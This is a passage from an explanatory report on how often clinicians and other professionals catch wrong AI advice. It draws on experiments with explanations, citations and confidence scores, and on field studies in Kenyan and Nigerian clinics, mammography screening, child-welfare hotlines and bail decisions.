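In screening, the two kinds of rarity combine. Suppose that three women in 1,000 have cancer and the software marks 90% of the cancers. A radiologist would then encounter an unmarked cancer about once in 3,300 examinations, far less often than the rarest targets appeared in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

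The closest evidence on rare automation failures comes from monitoring tasks. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people watched gauges and numerical displays. Lyell and colleagues cite it as evidence that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, and conclude that clinicians will be even less able to notice when such a system fails. This is plausible, but watching a gauge is much simpler than judging a diagnosis.

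The effect could be weaker for expert review. Someone searching a bag finds a weapon only by looking for it, whereas a physician who has already formed an opinion may notice a conflicting diagnosis without looking for errors. A very unusual mistake may also stand out because the system is normally so good. But a physician who reads the AI's answer first has no opinion to compare it with, and an omission doesn't stand out. Reviewers may also find errors in text harder to spot than weapons in a bag, because they don't know in advance what the error will look like.

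A more accurate assistant's errors may also be harder to catch, even for attentive experts. As developers fix the obvious mistakes, those that remain may be concentrated in cases that experts find difficult too. In the previous section's terms, difficult cases lower k, while inattention lowers h.

Even so, a more accurate assistant will often be safer overall. If e is the share of advice that is wrong and c is the catch rate, the share of all cases in which wrong advice gets past the reviewer is:

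uncaught errors = e × (1 − c)

Here are some invented figures for an assistant before and after an upgrade:

| | Wrong advice | Catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| After a large improvement | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| After a small improvement | 8% | 30% | 5.6% |

The large improvement cuts uncaught errors by two-thirds, even though reviewers have become much worse at catching them. The small improvement slightly increases uncaught errors, because the fall in the catch rate outweighs the gain in accuracy. In both cases, reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, which matters most if those errors are more harmful than the ones the upgrade removed. The formula doesn't account for that possibility because it counts all errors equally.

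A randomised experiment could test whether rarity itself lowers the catch rate. Researchers would assign clinicians to assistants that are wrong in 30%, 5% or 1% of cases and compare how often each group catches the same set of wrong answers, so that the errors are equally difficult for everyone. Each disease would also have to be equally common in every group, so that the effect of rare errors isn't confused with the effect of rare diseases. Another group would judge the same cases without AI to show how many cases clinicians get right on their own. The experiment would have to last long enough for habits to form, and clinicians should not be told after each case whether they were right, since they seldom find out at work.

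Such an experiment would need to be large. Measuring a catch rate to within about five percentage points takes around 400 reviews of wrong advice. If 30% of the advice is wrong, that requires about 1,300 reviews in total, but if 1% is wrong, it requires 40,000, such as 200 clinicians reviewing 200 cases each. This helps explain why experimenters plant so many errors. An experiment with rare errors would show how much, if at all, those experiments overstate the catch rate for an assistant that is nearly always right.

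## Do explanations, citations and confidence scores help experts spot errors?

Developers often try to make advice easier to check by showing extra information with the answer. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, a citation points to a source, and a confidence score estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

Explanations could help experts spot errors because bad reasons can be easier to recognise than bad answers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. A closer look at the model revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Priests presumably visit patients whom the staff already expect to die, so the predictions could go wrong if visiting patterns changed. A physician who saw only a risk score could not know that it depended on priests' visits,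 but might discount the score if "visited by a priest" were listed among the reasons.

People found that flaw by examining the whole model, but a clinician usually sees one explanation for one patient and has to recognise the problem from that.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot an AI's errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Six of the cases came with an AI's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians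 to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The explanation was a heat map, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. A clinician who understood such a map could have seen that the model was reacting to the patient's age.

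Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows how it changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | About −9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. With the biased model alone, the clinicians gave about 85% as many correct answers as they did unaided, much like the residents and dermatologists who saw wrong readings of heart traces and skin images. But these figures average over three possible diagnoses for each patient. If the biased model was right about some of them, the clinicians' accuracy on the others fell by more than the average shows.

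This should have been a favourable test for explanations, because the model's flaw was visible in the picture. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Hospital physicians read X-rays but seldom read heat maps, and they may not have known what a heat map for a sound prediction looks like. The study doesn't show whether training would have helped.

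Ordinary misreadings are probably even harder to spot from a heat map. If a model mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, its heat map may highlight the lungs, just as it would for a correct diagnosis. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* warns of the same problem in models that use other data, because the features that contribute most to correct predictions may overlap with those that contribute most to incorrect ones.

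### Why higher accuracy doesn't mean more errors caught

Other studies have found small or uncertain benefits from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions. When they were also given highlighted images, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

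Dermatologists have done somewhat better with explanations designed to resemble their own. One such system marked regions of a skin lesion and described in words why they suggested melanoma or a harmless mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that these explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not clearly improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and that the more experienced ones gained about as much as the rest.

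Neither result shows that the dermatologists caught more errors. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no useful information.

The invented physician from the first section shows how this can happen. In 100 cases, she kept four right answers despite wrong advice and gave up four others. She also rejected right advice in nine cases where her own answer was wrong. Suppose persuasive explanations lead her to accept about half of the advice she used to reject, whether or not it is right. She accepts five of the nine right suggestions and gives up two of the four right answers she had kept. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But her RSR falls from 50% to 25% and her catch rate from 27% to 13%.

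Explanations may also make people agree with the AI sooner. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared types of explanation in chest X-ray reading, including marks on the relevant part of the image and similar images from other patients. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from radiology that heat maps led people to defer to the AI's diagnoses faster, whether or not they were correct. This saves time when the diagnosis is right but leaves less time to notice an error.

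### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared explanations written by a language model with other kinds. An image model diagnosed a photograph of a skin condition. Participants then saw one of four displays: the diagnosis with the model's confidence, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

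In the first experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from moles. The table shows how seeing the AI's answer changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations persuaded people without helping them judge the diagnosis. In one case, the image model mistook a mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it applied loose criteria to ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

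GPT-4V wrote its text after another model had made the diagnosis, so the text could not show how that model had reached it. The argument that experts can spot a wrong answer by the bad reasons given for it depends on those reasons being the ones that produced the answer.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Wrong AI predictions had little measurable effect on their accuracy with any of the displays. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas the explanation itself may help convince less experienced people.

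That is plausible, but these physicians had very few right answers that wrong advice could overturn. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. About half of them answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the others, the whole group would have had about 22 such answers, or five or six for each display. With so few, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of wrong advice, let alone a difference between explanations.

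The physicians did use the AI's advice when it was right. With its help, the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct rose by 21.5 percentage points, and the share in which any of their three diagnoses was correct rose by 43.5 points. They may often have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without ranking it first. That is a cautious way to use advice, but it would be difficult in practice when only one treatment can go ahead.

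Xu and colleagues also report that physicians were more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before answering, especially with written explanations, where the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher. The study counted physicians as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. But at 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would have about a three-in-four chance of missing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Each combination of display and order also had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to fewer than four people.

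*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites these experiments as evidence that deference depends on the user and the task. That conclusion is reasonable, but the public and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in deference was due to expertise. The comparison between physicians and 320 medical students is better evidence, because the students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more.

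### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations give readers a more concrete check because they can compare the answer with its source. Chanda and colleagues studied this with CORA, an assistant that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes them to a language model and lists the passages behind its answer.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own. They were not told in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

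Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. They switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases where it was right and they were initially wrong (RAIR), and kept their own in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong (RSR). They distinguished right advice from wrong far better than the German dermatologists, who kept most of their right answers but accepted only a tenth of the AI's corrections.

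The result changes when cases are split by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer. The paper's counts and rates are enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | A source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 568 | 168 |
| CORA wrong | 46 (8%) | 46 (27%) |
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
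| Catch rate | 8 of 46 (17%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer that no source seemed to support, physicians who already had the right answer nearly always kept it. When a source did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases. Apparent support was still useful information, since CORA was wrong much less often when a source seemed to support its answer. But half of CORA's wrong answers seemed supported, and the physicians caught few of those.

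Overall, the physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, or 34%. They had answered 48 of the 92 questions correctly before seeing CORA's answer, so in the terms used earlier, k was 0.52 and h was 0.65. In the other 44 cases, the physician was also wrong at first, and none went on to find the right answer. The sources could in principle have revealed these errors, because the physicians had just read passages on the topic. In six of the 23 lost answers, physicians abandoned a right answer even though CORA had given the same one.

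The split by support does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in, because the physicians rated the support themselves and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who was unsure of her answer, or who already found CORA's convincing, may have read the sources more generously. The instructions told physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought the answer was right, but people may not be able to. CORA's more plausible mistakes may also have come with more plausible sources, and physicians might have accepted those mistakes even without citations. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

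The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals for RSR are wide, running from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, though, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Switching to CORA's answer also made sense for a physician who wanted to be right as often as possible. In the 144 cases with apparent support where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was right 121 times. Physicians would have given more right answers if they had always switched in those cases, but they would have caught none of CORA's errors, which is a serious problem if the physician is there to catch them.

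Chanda and colleagues think the physicians did not reliably distinguish sources that proved an answer from sources that merely covered the same subject. Suppose an assistant recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman's acne and cites a guideline that lists doxycycline as a treatment for acne. The source is genuine and supports part of the answer, but doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy. A reader who checks only whether the drug and the disease match would miss the error. An answer can also be wrong when its source fully supports it, because the source may be outdated or may not apply to the patient.

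The study probably made the sources easier to check than they would be at work. The researchers excluded questions with more than five cited passages, highlighted relevant sentences, and made physicians judge every source before continuing. Busy clinicians may not open the sources at all. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, whereas at work a respected name could make a weak citation more convincing. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in a language model's answers.

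### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and is wrong in 100 of them. It is 97% confident in 800 answers and 62% confident in the other 200, and both figures match how often it is right. The 800 contain 24 errors and the 200 contain 76. A reviewer with time for only 200 checks would encounter 76 errors if she checked the low-confidence answers, compared with about 20 if she picked answers at random. However, she would not check any of the 24 errors in the high-confidence answers.

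An X-ray study suggests that it can help to give physicians the cases an AI is unsure about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined the diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Physicians were more accurate than the AI when the AI had low confidence, and the AI was often more accurate when the physicians were unsure. Having the AI read the X-rays first and leave uncertain cases to physicians gave better results than either alone. But nobody reviews the AI's confident answers under that arrangement, so it doesn't help catch confident mistakes.

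It is less clear whether people catch more errors when they see a confidence score. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, primary care physicians gained 25.8 points in accuracy when they saw only the diagnosis and its confidence score, and 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. That difference could be due to chance. Every group that saw the diagnosis also saw the confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show what the score contributed. The follow-up trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier provides more direct evidence that such information helps, since cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised the physicians' scores.

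Confidence scores are least useful when the model is confidently wrong. In the large chest X-ray experiment, the AI's probabilities did the most harm when they were furthest from the right answer. The model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80 would also have given many of its mistakes high scores. Scores can match a model's overall accuracy and still be badly wrong for one group of patients. A reviewer who uses them to decide what to check would then skip the cases that most need checking.

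### Labelling the source of the advice

Telling clinicians that advice comes from an AI is a simpler warning. It should make them check the advice more carefully if they trust machines less than colleagues.

Telling physicians that advice comes from an AI seems, on its own, to have little effect on what they do. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. These rates don't show how many errors the physicians would catch under either label. The chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues is more informative on that point, because labelling advice as AI-generated lowered radiologists' opinion of it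 without measurably changing their diagnoses.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with the public, found a similar gap between opinions and decisions. It labelled health advice as coming from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only about 1% in whether they thought someone should follow it.

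The double-reading study of mammograms is a partial exception, because radiologists corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a person had made the first reading. But they had also practised with that AI and read about its usual failures. Knowing that advice comes from an AI may not help experts much unless they also have some idea of how it tends to fail.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

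Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) respond to the disappointing results on explanations by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. They tested this with mazes. Checking whether a traced route runs through a wall takes much less work than solving a hard maze. For hard mazes, explanations that traced the route did reduce over-reliance.

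The reviewer in the earlier example spent five minutes on each check and found an error every 100 minutes. If explanations cut each check to 30 seconds, the reviewer would find an error every ten minutes, and checking every answer might then be worth the time.

The effort needed to check an explanation may explain some of the differences between the medical studies. With a heat map, the physician still has to work out what the highlighted area shows, which is most of the original task. A dermatologist can confirm or reject with a quick look an explanation that names a particular feature at a particular place on a skin lesion. However, only the later of the two studies that used such explanations found a clear improvement in accuracy. None of the medical studies was designed to compare the effort of checking, so the differences between them could have other causes.

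Medical explanations also rarely prove that an answer is correct, whereas you can confirm a maze route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A diagnosis can be wrong even if every reason given for it is true, since a patient with a fever and a cough may not have pneumonia. An explanation helps physicians check only what it mentions. In the drafted reply about the sick child, reasons for suspecting a stomach virus would not have helped a physician notice that the reply left out diabetic ketoacidosis. Some designers therefore show the evidence without a conclusion, so that physicians have to draw their own.

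Even an easy and decisive check can fail, as it did for nearly half of the medical students who looked up the drug named in a false alert.

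## What happens in real clinics and other workplaces?

In the few field studies that identify wrong advice, professionals rejected roughly 40% to 60% of it, a similar share to that in many of the experiments. There is much stronger evidence that they also rejected a lot of good advice.

### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers using field data can rarely tell which advice was wrong, and often nobody can work it out afterwards. When a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been false or the patient may have been lucky. Some decisions also prevent anyone from checking whether the advice was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

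Workplace records show little about the errors people catch. A physician who finds a dangerous mistake in a drafted reply may delete the draft and write her own, but so may a physician who finds it too long, and the system logs both the same way. People also under-report errors. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers in Nigeria after each patient whether a language model had made an error. The workers reported errors in 0.5% of consultations, but when they left the study, ten of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the model's output had contained errors. The researchers suspect that the paperwork discouraged people from reporting errors.

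Patients' health is a poor indirect measure of how often clinicians catch wrong advice, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose clinicians receive harmful advice for 8% of patients and follow it in 60% of those cases, and 2% of the patients affected get worse as a result. That adds about one bad outcome per 1,000 patients. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen of the health charity PATH estimates that a trial of one such tool would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The trial he helped to run had fewer than 10,000.

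### Drug alerts

Doctors have worked with automatic drug warnings for decades, and they dismiss a large share of them. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

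Taken at face value, these figures mean that of every 100 alerts, prescribers rightly overrode 28, wrongly overrode 25 and accepted 47. If all 47 accepted alerts were valid, prescribers overrode 25 of 72 valid alerts, a false override rate of 35%. The rate was higher if any accepted alerts were wrong. The catch rate is unknown because the researchers did not check how many accepted alerts were wrong.

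Wrongly overriding medication alerts can harm patients. Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

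The most detailed field evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year course. Penda's record system includes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on clinicians' notes.

In the first version of the system, clinicians pressed a button to ask for comments. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked for comments, and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The most common problems were unsuitable drugs and the omission of an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in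 42 and did not act on it in 48, a catch rate of 42%.

It is unclear how often these clinicians recognised that the advice was bad. They changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations, so they could have avoided much of the harmful advice by ignoring advice in general. The 42% may also be too low. If the tool didn't mention an important diagnosis and the clinician changed nothing, the final notes could contain the same omission, and a reviewer might have counted that as adopting the advice.

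The reviewers also judged that the tool's advice had reduced a risk in 118 consultations, compared with the 67 in which its harmful advice reached the final notes. They had safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 consultations.

The second version runs automatically while clinicians type. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. An alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

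*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians rated a sample of the notes from the study's main period and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

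These gains seem to have depended on active management. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether clinicians could see the alerts or the system recorded but hid them. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. They then coached clinicians, told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues', and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which could be due to chance.

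Coaching of this kind could also make clinicians worse at rejecting bad advice. The physicians who rated the notes found no significant treatment error in about 32% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so some clinicians who left an alert unresolved were probably right. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Penda's measure counts correctly overriding such an alert the same as ignoring a valid alert.

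But ignoring good alerts can be dangerous. Penda's safety reports included three cases in which clinicians had the tool and would probably have prevented or reduced harm by seeing and following its alerts. In one, an infant with low blood oxygen died. Red alerts did not always appear that early in the rollout, so the clinician may never have seen them. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

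A later randomised trial included 103 clinical officers and offered no special incentives to use the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher).

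An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 fully followed alerts and all 82 alerts rated below "mostly safe", the other 439 must have been failures to follow good advice fully. Clinicians in these clinics failed to fully follow good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

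### A second opinion in Nigeria

Most of the evidence that AI Consult improves care comes from physicians reading notes, and notes can improve more than care does. Abaluck and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was revised.

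The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones, although they had been trained to expect flaws and adopt only advice they agreed with.

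After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little or no improvement, presumably because good and bad changes largely cancelled out. The physicians' own plans were sometimes wrong too, but laboratory tests also showed little overall improvement. The health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more patients with any of these conditions.

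Physicians who only read the notes judged the benefit to be much larger. Academic physicians reviewed the plans for 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the treating physicians saw serious problems in the first plan or a large change in the second. The academics judged that the AI's comments reduced the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points. For the physicians who had examined these patients, the reduction was four points, which could be due to chance.

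The academics had more training and may have recognised benefits that the treating physicians missed, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. But the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the error reductions at Penda, where clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospital systems record whether staff use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed these records for 75 professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the model's instructions raised the share from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

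The New York staff used few of the drafts, whereas 35% to 45% of physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent a faulty draft unchanged. But low use doesn't show that staff checked the drafts carefully. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff may have rejected many of the other drafts for their length or tone.

If staff used one in five drafts regardless of accuracy, they would avoid 80% of the faulty ones without noticing a single error. To measure how well staff check drafts, researchers would have to identify the faulty ones and count how many of them the staff sent without correction. Usage records alone don't provide this information.

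Real drafts contain the kinds of omission that Biro and colleagues planted. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that AI drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask the right questions. For a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea, a draft suggested changes to her diet, whereas her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The analysis compared drafts with physicians' replies, so it can't show whether a physician who started from that draft would have thought to ask about pregnancy.

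### Radiologists who disagree with a screening AI

The German breast-screening study PRAIM (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) recorded what radiologists did when an AI contradicted their reading. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

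This happened in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They kept their original reading in the other 73%, so they did not defer to the AI by default.

It is harder to tell whether the radiologists were right to reject the AI's prompts. A rejected prompt led to no further tests unless another reader raised a concern, so some of those women may have had cancers that nobody found at the time. Radiologists also investigated some of the mammograms that the AI had labelled normal and found 20 cancers among them. Without later follow-up of all the women, nobody can say what share of the cancers missed by the AI these 20 represent.

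### A faulty risk score for child welfare

The best natural experiment on wrong advice comes from outside medicine. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

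A technical fault then fed the tool some incorrect data, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores to find which were wrong (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

When a case was marked as mandatory only because of the fault, workers overrode the label and did not investigate 43% of the time. They did so for 34% of all cases marked as mandatory, which suggests a modest ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

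The workers coped better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half in the first group and 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In cases where the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, workers were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

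These were omission errors, the kind that mammogram readers using detection software often missed. The hotline workers probably did better because they had information from the call and could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

The workers may have made these corrections without recognising any particular score as wrong, by relying mostly on the call and the records. They didn't ignore the tool entirely, since the share of cases they investigated among those that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. "Wrong" here means different from what the model should have calculated, and even the correctly calculated score may have been a poor guide to a child's safety.

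### Judges who override a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found much less benefit from human discretion. It studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

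The two findings are compatible. The child-welfare tool had lost information that the workers still had, so when they disagreed with it, they tended to be correcting its errors. The judges overrode an algorithm that was working as intended, and most of them seem to have had little useful information to add.

A reviewer can catch many errors and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A reviewer who overrides 43% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones corrects about four errors and introduces about 30. These rates are close to those in Allegheny County, but the calculation doesn't apply directly to the workers there, because the score covered only one kind of risk and a worker could have good reasons not to follow it even when it was correct.

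Reviewers may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

### How the field results compare with the experiments

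The table compares how often people rejected wrong advice with how often they rejected good advice, or advice in general. It includes the Swedish study of heart traces described earlier.

| Setting | Wrong advice rejected | Good or general advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish primary care, false rhythm diagnoses | About 60% | Not known |
| Penda Health, first version of AI Consult | 42% | No change in 62% of all consultations |
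| Allegheny County, "mandatory" labels | 43% | 34% of all labels |
| Outpatient drug alerts | Not known | At least 35% of valid alerts, by the estimate above |
| Penda Health, red alerts in the trial | Too few to say | 23% of all alerts, with another 57% only partly followed |

The rates in the middle column are within the range found in the experiments, where people often rejected between 20% and 60% of wrong advice. But the right-hand column suggests that people at work reject good advice more often than many participants in experiments do. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, for example, nurses and physicians rejected half of the wrong recommendations and only 16.5% of the right ones.

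One likely reason is that accepting advice takes no further effort in a written case, whereas at work it may mean another examination, another test or an awkward conversation with a patient who is about to leave. Penda's designers found that clinicians struggled to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the next steps to the patient. Clinicians who ignore much of the system's advice will avoid some wrong advice by accident, so a catch rate from the field can exaggerate how well people recognise errors.

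The field results provide little evidence on whether rare errors are harder to catch. The first version of AI Consult gave harmful advice in about 8% of consultations, far less often than the assistants in most experiments, and clinicians' catch rate was not unusually low. But clinicians generally neglected the tool, which could have hidden an effect of rarity.

### What it costs to disagree

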